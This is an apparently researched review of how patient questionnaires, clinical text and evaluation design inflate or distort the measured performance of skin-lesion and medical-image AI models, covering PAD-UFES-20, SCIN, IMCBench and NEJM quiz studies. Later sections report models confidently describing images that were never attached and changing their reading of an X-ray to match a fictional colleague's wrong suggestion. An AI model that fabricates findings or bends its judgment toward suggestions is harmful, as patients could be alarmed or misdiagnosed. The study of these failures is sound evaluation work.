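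Differences of a few points are uncertain. Barua and colleagues had only eight photographs of melanoma in their test set, so classifying one differently changes balanced accuracy by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the held-out patients, then reported its score on the same patients. They note that internal validation may overestimate performance.

### What happened when the form was missing

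Barua and colleagues also withheld the form from a trained model. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81.4 to 45.2 per cent, below the 67.3 per cent of a model trained on photographs alone. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, because no real record is entirely blank. This is the usual weakness of test-time ablation.

The model had learned from records in which a blank background section always went with a benign lesion. If it classified every lesion without a form as benign, it would miss all three cancers, and its balanced accuracy could not exceed 50 per cent. The observed 45.2 per cent fits this explanation, as do the 43.5 and 48.7 per cent of two smaller models that Barua and colleagues trained without hiding any answers. The researchers do not report how many cancers these models classified as benign, which would test the explanation.

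Hiding random answers during training reduced the loss to 7.8 points. This gets the model used to missing answers, and it also puts blanks into the records of cancer patients, so a blank no longer guarantees a benign lesion.

### One patient on both sides of the split

*PAD-UFES-20* has no official training and test split, and many patients contributed several photographs. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), which used 14 of the form's fields, describes a random split with 80 per cent of the data for training. If a patient has two photographs and one lands in the test set, the other has about an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set.

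The form makes this problem worse. Two photographs of one lesion come with the same age, body part, skin type, diameters and parental origins, a combination that few other patients share. A model can memorise which diagnosis goes with the combination and repeat that diagnosis at test time, even if the second photograph looks quite different. A random split can therefore exaggerate the value of the answers as well as the accuracy of the image network. Barua and colleagues name three recent methods whose papers do not report a split by patient. One of these papers reports a balanced accuracy of 78.5 per cent. Training the same model on a random split and on a split by patient would show how much of such a score comes from repeated patients.

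Splitting by lesion is not a safe alternative, because the lesion numbers contain errors. Pedersen and colleagues found 45 numbers that each belonged to two patients. They also found patients with one lesion listed under two numbers, sometimes with identical photographs and sometimes with one zoomed in further. In some of these pairs, the forms differed only on whether the lesion had changed. The dataset's creators confirmed that these were mistakes.

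A lesion with two numbers can end up in both the training and the test set if researchers split by lesion number, but not if they split by patient. When two patients share a lesion number, researchers who keep one photograph per lesion number discard a real case. Sources also disagree on the total number of lesions: Pacheco and colleagues give 1,641, while the ISIC Archive's *PAD-UFES-20* page and Wang and colleagues give 1,891. The 45 shared numbers are too few to explain the difference of 250.

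### Signs that define the diagnosis

Examiner-recorded signs play a larger part in the seven-point checklist dataset (DERM7PT). Raumanns and colleagues say it contains 1,011 cases with dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface. The checklist is a guide to diagnosing melanoma from seven signs: an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil, an atypical pattern of blood vessels, irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots or globules, and signs of regression, where part of the lesion has faded.

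Whether a model may use these signs depends on where the label comes from. Suppose a clinic labels a lesion as melanoma whenever it shows at least three of the seven signs. A model that receives the signs can reproduce every label by counting them, with an AUC of 1.0. Adding the image can't improve on that, so the image would appear to contribute nothing, even if a model with only the image reaches 0.80 and although the examiner found all seven signs by looking at the lesion. The ablation would then measure how the clinic defines melanoma rather than how well the model diagnoses it.

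If the label comes from a laboratory, the signs are real evidence, but they can still leak the examiner's opinion, as with the crackles in the pneumonia example. The leak is larger if the person recording the signs knows the laboratory result. In both cases, the model needs an expert to examine the patient first, so it cannot replace an expert in a clinic that has none.

A "management" field records whether the doctor chose to remove the lesion, check it again later or leave it alone. It raises the same problem as the biopsy field, because the doctor makes that choice after forming a view of the diagnosis. *Label leakage through file headers* makes a similar distinction for mammograms, which radiologists sort into BI-RADS categories. Category 0 is a step in the workflow rather than a state of the tissue.

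*Joint-Individual Fusion Structure with Fusion Attention Module for Multi-Modal Skin Cancer Classification* (2023) reports that adding other data to the images raised balanced accuracy from 67.0 to 77.2 per cent on PAD-UFES-20, and from 55.4 to 72.4 per cent on a collection abbreviated SPC, presumably the seven-point checklist dataset. The 17-point gain on SPC could come from useful patient history, an examiner's signs or a management decision. The scores don't show which, so a reader has to check the list of input fields before attributing the gain to the patients' answers.

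Developers can also use the signs to train a system that then needs only the image and the patient's data, and no examiner. Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues describe an earlier system that first learned to predict the checklist labels from images and then combined its predictions with the patient's data.

Pedersen and colleagues calculated signs directly from the pixels, for example measuring the blue-whitish veil by counting pixels within a certain range of colours. A simple model using ten such measurements reached an AUC of 0.75 for women and 0.73 for men, about as good as their neural network. The calculations did not use a dermatologist's suspected diagnosis, but they did depend on lesion outlines that people without training in dermatology had drawn by hand.

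### Which fields to leave out

Badgeley and colleagues restricted their hip fracture models to facts the hospital already had when it took the X-ray. The same rule works for skin lesions. A field may go into the model only if the future user will know its value before anyone has judged the lesion, and will have obtained it in the same way.

| Field | Risk | What a careful study does |
|---|---|---|
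| Biopsy, management | Follows from the suspected diagnosis | Excludes it |
| Patient and lesion numbers | Link photographs of the same person | Uses patient numbers to split the data, never as inputs |
| The seven checklist signs | May define the label or reflect the examiner's opinion | Excludes them if they define the label or if no examiner will be present |
| Diameter, raised or not | Recorded after the dermatologists' examination | Reports results with and without them |
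| Sex, smoking, skin type and other fields with many blanks | A blank means a benign lesion | Completes them for everybody or drops them |
| Itch, pain, bleeding, growth, change | The patient or student may already know the dermatologists' opinion | Keeps them, and tests the model on answers given before the examination |

The diameters need particular care. Pacheco and colleagues checked them against the photographs and corrected or deleted values far too large for the lesion shown, but a user's own measurements will not have been checked this way.

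The right choice also depends on who will use the model. A dermatologist can record whether a lesion is raised, but someone photographing their own skin at home has to judge this without training. Wang and colleagues gave their final model all 21 fields, so their scores do not show how well it would work with only the fields a patient can report. Comparing a model trained on the photograph and the patient's answers with one that also receives the examiner's signs would show how much those signs add to accuracy.

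## General-purpose AI models given patients' own skin photographs and symptoms

In PAD-UFES-20, the people who filled in the forms could have known what the dermatologists thought. The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) avoids this problem because members of the public submitted their photographs and answers online before dermatologists saw them. Researchers have since used SCIN to test general-purpose vision-language models.

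### Five thousand cases from search advertisements

*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 5,033 cases with 10,408 photographs. For eight months from March 2023, the researchers showed advertisements to adults in the United States who searched on a phone for terms such as "rash pictures" or "hives on skin". Contributors uploaded one to three photographs and could then answer ten questions by ticking boxes or choosing from menus.

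About 80 per cent of contributors reported the problem's location, texture and duration. They judged for themselves whether the skin was raised, using diagrams as a guide. About 75 per cent answered a question about symptoms such as itching, bleeding and pain, but only half gave their age or sex. Of the problems, 54 per cent had begun within the past week. Rashes, infections and contact dermatitis made up over 70 per cent of the cases. Growths made up less than 5 per cent, whereas nearly half the photographs in PAD-UFES-20 show cancers.

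The dermatologist had not yet seen the case, so their opinion cannot have influenced these answers, but what the contributor had just read may have. Someone who has been comparing their rash with pictures of hives may be more likely to tick "itching".

The labels are a bigger problem. One to three dermatologists named the likely conditions for each case without examining the person, and Ward and colleagues warn that these labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis. The dermatologists could also read the contributor's answers. If someone with a month-old rash ticks "one day" by mistake, a dermatologist may choose hives over eczema, and a model that receives the same answer may do so too. The model's answer would then be scored as correct because it matches the dermatologist's label, even though both relied on a false answer.

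It is hard to tell how much the answers influenced the dermatologists. They could offer a diagnosis for 93 per cent of cases when three of them had all ten answers, but for only 59 per cent when one of them had none. The number of dermatologists could account for much of that gap. If a case counts as diagnosable when at least one dermatologist names a condition, three who each succeed independently 59 per cent of the time would together reach 1 − 0.41³, or 93 per cent. In practice, dermatologists tend to fail on the same poor photographs, so the answers probably did help. The dermatologists' confidence also rose with the number of answers, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.15).

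### Three models, with and without the answers

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These are low- and mid-priced models, so the results do not show what the companies' best models can do. Each model diagnosed every case once from the photographs alone and once with the contributor's answers as well, and could list up to three conditions.

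Dolphin and Knowles started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to diagnose. SCIN's public files combine the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list without marking where each dermatologist's diagnoses begin. Dolphin and Knowles assumed that each dermatologist had listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence marked the start of the next dermatologist's list. This gave a valid division for 78 cases. The method favoured hard cases, because three dermatologists who each give one diagnosis with full confidence produce no rise. The 78 cases had more competing diagnoses and less confident dermatologists than the 240 excluded cases.

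For each case, the researchers held out one dermatologist and compared that person's diagnoses with those of the other two. They also compared the model's diagnoses with those of the same two dermatologists, allowing the model only as many diagnoses as the held-out dermatologist had listed. Holding out each dermatologist in turn gave 234 comparisons. In the table, arrows point from the results with photographs alone to the results with photographs and answers.

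| What counts as agreement | Held-out dermatologist | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that either of the two listed | 0.744 | 0.568 → 0.641 | 0.684 → 0.645 | 0.551 → 0.530 |
| First diagnosis is one that either listed | 0.581 | 0.432 → 0.500 | 0.551 → 0.506 | 0.342 → 0.393 |
| Any diagnosis that both listed | 0.308 | 0.248 → 0.261 | 0.308 → 0.273 | 0.192 → 0.205 |
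| First diagnosis is the pair's joint favourite | 0.286 | 0.218 → 0.226 | 0.291 → 0.251 | 0.171 → 0.222 |

With the patients' answers added, Claude agreed with the dermatologists more often on all four measures, while Gemini agreed less often on all four. GPT-4o-mini agreed slightly less often on the loosest measure and more often on the other three. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that the effect of patient data depends on the model, and they do not speculate about the cause.

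The differences may be due to chance. Claude's gain of 7.3 points on the loosest measure amounts to 17 of the 234 comparisons, and since each case appears three times, that is equivalent to fewer than six cases. The study gives no confidence intervals, but if adding the answers changed the result for a fifth of the cases, some for better and some for worse, the 95 per cent interval for the net change would extend roughly ten points either way. Every change in the table is smaller than that. The four measures also score the same lists of diagnoses, so changes in the same direction on all four are not independent evidence.

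The researchers could have used the combined diagnoses for all 318 cases to compare a model with itself, with and without the answers. This larger sample would have halved the width of that interval. They needed to know which dermatologist gave which diagnosis only to compare models with people.

The scoring method could also produce a gain without better diagnosis. Software matched each condition a model named to one of SCIN's categories and counted the condition as wrong if none matched. For photographs alone, it matched every diagnosis by Gemini and GPT-4o-mini but only 89.4 per cent of Claude's, which tended to be more specific. Dolphin and Knowles do not report the match rate for photographs with answers. If the answers led Claude to use standard names more often, its agreement would rise even if it diagnosed the same conditions.

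Some categories differ mainly by body part, such as fungal infection of the groin and of the foot. A close-up may show a fungal infection without showing where it is. The contributor's answer about the body part then lets the model choose the correct category instead of a similar one. This is a legitimate use of the answer, but it helps the model name the infection more than recognize it.

### The arms of a full test

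Even a large and certain gain for Claude would not show that it combined the two inputs, because it might have used only the answers when given both. Testing this requires a run with the answers alone, and the four-cell formula also requires a run with neither input. The score with neither input would be above zero, because a model that always lists eczema and other common rashes will sometimes agree with a dermatologist.

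For Claude on the loosest measure, the formula gives

0.641 − 0.568 − v(answers) + v(neither) = 0.073 − (gain from the answers alone).

The published results fit either a negative or a positive interaction. If the answers alone raised agreement from 0.20 to 0.45, the interaction would be −0.18, and the answers and photographs would provide largely the same information. If the answers alone raised it only to 0.22, the interaction would be +0.05, and the answers would be useful mainly alongside the photographs. For Gemini, the interaction would be negative unless the answers alone led to worse diagnoses than no information.

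A full test would need these arms:

| Photographs | Answers | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Agreement from naming common conditions |
| Patient's own | None | What the photographs provide |
| None | Patient's own | What the answers provide |
| Patient's own | Patient's own | What the model achieves with both |
| Patient's own | Another patient's | Whether a gain depends on the answers being true |
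| Another patient's | Patient's own | Whether the model uses the photographs when it has answers |
| Patient's own | Patient's own, run again | How much the output varies by chance |

Dolphin and Knowles ran the second and fourth arms, but they queried each model only once per case in each condition. The repeat matters because a language model can give different diagnoses when asked the same question twice.

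The test would also need dermatologists to label some cases from the photographs alone, because SCIN's existing labels come from dermatologists who had more information than a model given only the photographs. Even without the patients' answers, Gemini matched the held-out dermatologist on the two strictest measures, although the dermatologists themselves agreed less than a third of the time on such hard cases.

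### Withholding the photograph from a simulated consultation

In a conversation, the patient's words can supply much of the information lost when a photograph is missing. *IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as health assistants that chat with a patient about a skin problem. The photographs are real and come with biopsy results, but another language model plays the patient. Each patient also has a software-generated medical record listing conditions, medicines, allergies and laboratory results.

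Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on safety, accuracy and how well the assistant handled uncertainty. The safety score depends mainly on whether the assistant firmly refers a patient who needs to see a doctor, and the accuracy score mainly on how well it describes the lesion. After the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions, the models' average safety score was within one point of the clinicians' average in 88.6 per cent of 35 conversations, about as close as two clinicians came to each other. However, the researchers had used the same 35 conversations to adjust the instructions.

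The researchers then withheld either the photograph or the record from four models, with 150 scenarios for each. The table shows how far the safety score fell, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Without the photograph | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 (0.08 to 0.49) | 0.19 (−0.01 to 0.38) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.35) |
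| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.40) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Nova 2 Lite Think | 0.07 (−0.11 to 0.26) | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.57) |
| Average | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.32) |

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 3.60 with all inputs and 3.32 without the photograph. Without a photograph, the models still had the patient's description of the lesion's colour, shape and size, so these small drops do not show that the models barely used the photographs. Xenochristou and colleagues therefore say that the drop measures what the photograph adds to a layperson's description, not its full value.

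This masking is stronger than it would be with real patients, because a language model produced each description by rewriting a clinical caption of the same photograph in everyday words. In one description, the patient reports a brown splotch with "a really uneven, jagged edge", a feature that doctors look for in melanoma. A model tested without the photograph therefore still received part of an expert's reading of it. A cleaner test would include patients who say only that they have a spot on the foot and would like to know what it is.

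The safety score is also a crude measure of whether a model uses the photograph. An assistant that refers everybody to a doctor can score well without using it, because the scoring rules do not penalise unnecessary referrals for harmless conditions unless they are alarmist. The accuracy score would be more sensitive, but the researchers left it out of this comparison because it would be unfair to mark an assistant on its description of a photograph it never received.

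The drop without the record is also hard to interpret. A language model given the true diagnosis chose the most plausible record for each photograph from a pool of 97, so the record may hint at the diagnosis, as the biopsy field does in PAD-UFES-20. The assistant also loses points under the scoring rules if it overlooks relevant facts in the record. If the judges still had the record when the assistant did not, they would have deducted points for omitting facts it could not know. Removing the record barely changed the accuracy score (a difference of −0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.07), so the record seems to have affected the advice more than the description of the lesion.

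### When the patient describes the lesion wrongly

Another experiment in the study gives more evidence of how models weigh words against photographs. Xenochristou and colleagues ran four versions of each of 100 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The simulated patient was either clear and accurate or vague and wrong about at least two visible features, and the photograph was either good or artificially degraded.

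| Patient | Photograph | Accuracy | Uncertainty handling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Good | 3.29 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| Clear | Degraded | 2.63 | 3.80 | 3.26 |
| Unclear | Good | 2.58 | 3.81 | 3.23 |
| Unclear | Degraded | 2.58 | 3.80 | 3.22 |

The four-cell formula gives 3.29 − 2.63 − 2.58 + 2.58 = +0.66 for accuracy. The researchers conclude that an accurate description needs both a usable photograph and a patient who describes the problem well.

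A good photograph made no difference when the patient was wrong. This is odd if the models read the lesion's appearance from the photograph, because it shows the colour and texture whatever the patient says and so should have helped most in these cases. The models may have repeated the patient's errors instead of correcting them from the photograph. Or they may have noticed the conflict and become more cautious, which would lose them accuracy points for specific detail and fits the higher scores for handling uncertainty. Counting how often each model repeated the patient's false colour or size would distinguish these explanations.

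A model can also bring the photograph's content into the conversation by describing it. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Google's medical chat system AMIE that decides when to ask for a photograph and then describes it in detail. An ablation that removed the photograph after this step would miss most of its influence, because the description would remain in the conversation. Researchers would have to withhold the photograph from the start, and the system might then ask the patient different questions.

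### What a single answer is worth

All these experiments add or remove the patient's information all at once. Google's earlier work on skin disease offers a way to measure each answer separately. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, published in 2020, describes a network trained only for this task, on photographs and clinical data from 16,114 remote consultations. Ward and colleagues later used its labelling method for SCIN.

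Freyberg, Guha Roy and colleagues (2024), in *MINT*, used data from the same consultations to decide which of 25 questions are worth asking a particular patient. Their method starts with a diagnosis from the photographs. For each unanswered question, it gives the network each possible answer and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The average change is the question's value. The method then asks the highest-value question, adds the patient's real answer and repeats the process until no remaining question's value exceeds a set threshold.

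For example, a network might give eczema and ringworm a probability of 50 per cent each. If the patient says the rash is spreading, the probability of ringworm rises to 80 per cent, and if not, it falls to 40 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the distance measures that Freyberg and colleagues tried, is 0.22 for the first change and 0.02 for the second, so the question's value is their average, 0.12. This average treats both answers as equally likely, but the network's probabilities are consistent only if a quarter of such patients say yes, because 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. Weighting the answers accordingly lowers the value to 0.07. The unweighted average therefore overrates questions whose rare answers would change the diagnosis a lot.

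The calculation is a counterfactual test of how much the network relies on the answer to a question. It does not use the correct diagnosis, so a question that triggers a shortcut also gets a high value. To test whether the answers improve the diagnosis, Freyberg and colleagues compared accuracy on 2,099 test cases, counting a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the network's top three.

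| Inputs | Photographs used, average | Questions asked, median | Correct in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 4.37 | 0 | 56.1% |
| All photographs and all answers | 4.37 | 25 | 63.1% |
| Selected photographs and answers | 3.15 | 8 | 61.2% |
| Selected photographs and answers, stricter selection | 2.79 | 4 | 59.5% |

All 25 answers together added seven points. This figure is more trustworthy than those from most test-time ablations because the researchers hid randomly chosen answers during training, as Barua and colleagues did. But the dermatologists who set the correct diagnoses had read the answers, as in SCIN, and the study didn't test the answers without the images.

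For the first ten questions, choosing questions by value worked no better than asking them in random order. Much of the saving therefore came from choosing when to stop. Still, for 17 of 26 categories of skin disease, the program asked a significantly different mix of questions than it asked patients overall.

Giving the network all the inputs instead of only the selected ones turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in 50 cases and corrected a wrong one in 138. The researchers attribute the 50 errors to noise in some inputs. Patients' answers can therefore help a model on average but still mislead it in particular cases, and Gemini's losses on 78 hard cases do not show that it would lose on SCIN as a whole.

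Applying this method to the models that Dolphin and Knowles tested would require a different output. Those models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but their ratings for the first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and hardly varied between easy and hard cases. Changing a patient's answer would probably not move the rating, even if it changed the diagnosis. Researchers could instead give a model the same case many times, with and without the answer, and count how often each diagnosis comes first.

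## Models that answer medical image questions without the image

Dolphin and Knowles did not test their models on the patients' answers alone, but other researchers have run a similar test with medical quiz questions. They give a vision-language model the text of each question without the image and count how many it still answers correctly.

### Image, text and both

In the Image Challenge of the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), readers look at a medical image and choose one of five answers. The accompanying text ranges from just "What is the diagnosis?" to a patient history of more than a hundred words. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 945 of these cases. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo.

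| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither (random choice) | 20% |
| Image only | 37% |
| Text only | 48% |
| Image and text | 63% |
| Journal readers, with image and text | 49% |

The four-cell formula gives 63 − 37 − 48 + 20 = −2 points, so on average each input added almost as much when the other was present as it did alone. This result depends on how one scores refusals. Buckley and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and the model often refused when it had no image and only a short question. If it always refused when given neither input, the score for that cell would be 0 instead of 20, and the interaction would be −22 points.

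Accuracy also depended strongly on text length, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4V Turbo did no better with both inputs than with the image alone when the text was shortest, and no better than with the text alone when it was longest. Both inputs contributed only at lengths in between. When the cases were ordered by text length and divided into tenths, the model's accuracy with both inputs rose from each tenth to the next by about 10 per cent of its previous value. The increase was 9 to 12 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.2-90B, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and LLaVA-Med-v1.5, an open medical model.

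The journal's readers did not do better with longer texts, but the texts may still have helped them, because the researchers did not assign text lengths at random. The editors may write more when an image is hard to interpret, and recent cases have longer texts than old ones. *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, describes a similar finding by a team at Yonsei University in Seoul. In that study, the models were less accurate on Image Challenge cases with shorter texts, but about as accurate without the image as with it.

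Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores. GPT-4V Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023, was correct in 89 per cent of the 35 cases published after that date, compared with 79 per cent of those from the preceding five years.

The journal version, *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to eight models and 1,090 cases and again found that accuracy rose with the amount of informative text. The cases include 69 long case reports, each with a full history and test results. A physician graded GPT-4V's diagnoses for these reports and found that they were worse when the model also received the images.

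### Text that points to the wrong disease

Buckley and colleagues then took the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added misleading text. In one version, a fictional colleague suggested that the patient's symptoms fitted one of the wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 100 to 27 per cent, and the model chose the suggested disease 68 per cent of the time. In the other version, a made-up patient history pointed to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 7 per cent. The 100 per cent baseline is somewhat too high, because the researchers used only cases the model had answered correctly and its answers can change from run to run, but this cannot account for drops of this size. The accuracy of OpenAI's later model o3 fell from 84 to 28 per cent with a misleading history.

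Some movement towards the colleague's suggestion is reasonable, since a doctor should take a suspected diagnosis more seriously when the symptoms fit it. But the model also changed its description of the image to match the suggestion, which is harder to defend. One X-ray, taken after a car accident, showed air around a man's lung. When the colleague suggested a torn aorta, GPT-4V Turbo reported a widened space between the lungs, a classic sign of that injury. When the colleague suggested broken vertebrae, it reported irregular vertebrae in the same X-ray. It accepted all four wrong suggestions for this X-ray. In another case, a large hairy birthmark, it rejected all four and named the correct diagnosis each time.

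Newer models can make the same mistake. The AI data company Mercor (2026) gave six models a photograph of an infected insect bite with a history that suggested Lyme disease, and ran each model five times. Some models chose the antibiotic for Lyme disease on every run. Without the history, the six models recommended the right treatment in 21 of 30 runs. Mercor chose this single question as an illustration, so the results don't show how often such errors occur.

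Ordinary case histories help much more often than they harm. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Physicians for Medical Diagnosis* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao on 272 Image Challenge cases, and adding the clinical text raised accuracy by 28 to 42 percentage points. A supplement, *Possible Explanations for Diagnostic Errors After Adding Clinical Text*, lists 13 cases in which the text led to a wrong diagnosis. In one, the text mentioned a cough and breathlessness, and the wrong diagnosis was bleeding in the lungs, although the X-ray had the "sandstorm" look of a rare disease in which tiny stones form in the air sacs. In another, the text mentioned a tick bite and fever, and the wrong diagnosis was Rocky Mountain spotted fever. The correct diagnosis was tularaemia, which ticks also carry.

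The supplement presents these explanations only as possibilities and does not name the model. At least one entry is doubtful, because it attributes an error to an elderly patient's swollen tongue but lists the correct diagnosis as Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome, which doctors normally recognise in infancy. Removing the suspected phrase from each text and asking the model again would show whether the phrase caused the error.

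### Questions chosen to need the image

If the text of a question contains no clues, a model without the image should do no better than chance. Microsoft researchers tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They first removed the images from two sets of quiz questions, from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would give 20 per cent. Arrows in the table point from the score with the image to the score without it.

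| Model | All NEJM questions | All JAMA questions | 175 selected questions, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 3.4% |

Four of the five models scored well above chance on the selected questions. With the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent on them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 per cent and o3 61.7 per cent.

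GPT-4o's score of 3.4 per cent amounts to six correct answers out of 175. The model frequently refused to answer without the image, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. Comparing the models would require the number of refusals, because six correct answers out of 30 attempts would amount to guessing, while six out of 12 would be a higher rate than GPT-5's. Even with that number, the comparison could mislead, because GPT-4o might have answered only the easier questions. Gu, Fu and colleagues point out that refusing may be the better behaviour, although it gives the worst score.

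Two further experiments suggest that the other models found clues in the answer options. When the researchers changed the order of the options, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent, and the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by similar amounts. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5's 5.7-point drop amounts to only ten questions. The same reordering raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points when the image was included, a rise the researchers attributed largely to chance.

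Replacing the wrong options had a larger effect. When all four came from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to exactly 20 per cent, while its score with the image rose to 90.9 per cent. The correct answer was still on the list, so GPT-5 must have been using the relation between that answer and the original wrong options. It may have memorised the five options from an online copy of the quiz, or it may have inferred which disease would lead a quiz writer to choose the other four as wrong options.

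The models also rarely chose "Unknown" when it replaced one of the wrong options, and their scores rose by about 5 to 8 points. Guessing at random among the other four options, instead of all five, raises the expected score from 20 to 25 per cent.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60 per cent of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. For example, GPT-5 reported clear lungs on a missing chest X-ray. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5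 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also judged whether each answer expressed doubt. Every answer it did not flag counted as a mirage, so a vague answer that described nothing would also count. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, unless the prompt stated that it had one attachment.

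Asadi and colleagues falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times each for a skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide. Overall, the model named a disease more often than it reported a normal finding or refused to answer, and the diseases included melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore alarm a patient, although the exact rates apply only to prompts that claim an image is attached.

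### The mirage score

The same team also ran four models on six public benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8 per cent) in MicroVQA, a benchmark on microscope images. With the images it scored 61.5 per cent, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, is 43.8/61.5, or 71 per cent. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images.

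The score can mislead because it gives credit for chance. With five options, a model that picks at random is right 20 per cent of the time, which would be a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. The problem is worse in VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model scores 70 per cent with the image, guessing at random without it would give a mirage score of 71 per cent. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer figure. The last column below shows this figure for MicroVQA and for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, using accuracies calculated from the counts that Asadi and colleagues report.

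| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Above chance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

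Even after this correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their advantage over chance. Gemini 3 Pro kept much less. Its figures also conflict with the team's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images, and adding them raised its accuracy by 36.7 points. These figures come from a later experiment in the study, so they may belong to a separate run.

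In that experiment, the researchers deleted every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on them with images was 15.4 per cent, below chance. This method also deletes questions that do need the image, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of them (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are therefore a selection of hard ones and ones with misleading text. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned set only to compare the models used to clean it.

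### Why an instruction to guess lowers the score

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told the image was missing.

Their explanation is that the announcement changes how the model answers. When the model has to guess, it reasons cautiously from clues it can name, such as the patient's age or the most common diagnosis. Without the announcement, it answers as it did in training, when an image accompanied the question. It then also draws on patterns in how a benchmark's questions and answers are worded, and perhaps on remembered questions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports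 this explanation.

This is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not examine the model's inner workings. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which alone could change some answers. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that passes the guessing test may still contain many questions that a model can answer without the image.

A model's score without an image depends on how researchers remove the image, just as the brain tumour results of Swift and colleagues depended on what replaced the missing input.

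### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot take images. It has three billion parameters, and they trained it on the text of 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-back questions, it scored higher than every frontier model in the comparison and more than 10 per cent higher than the radiologists' average.

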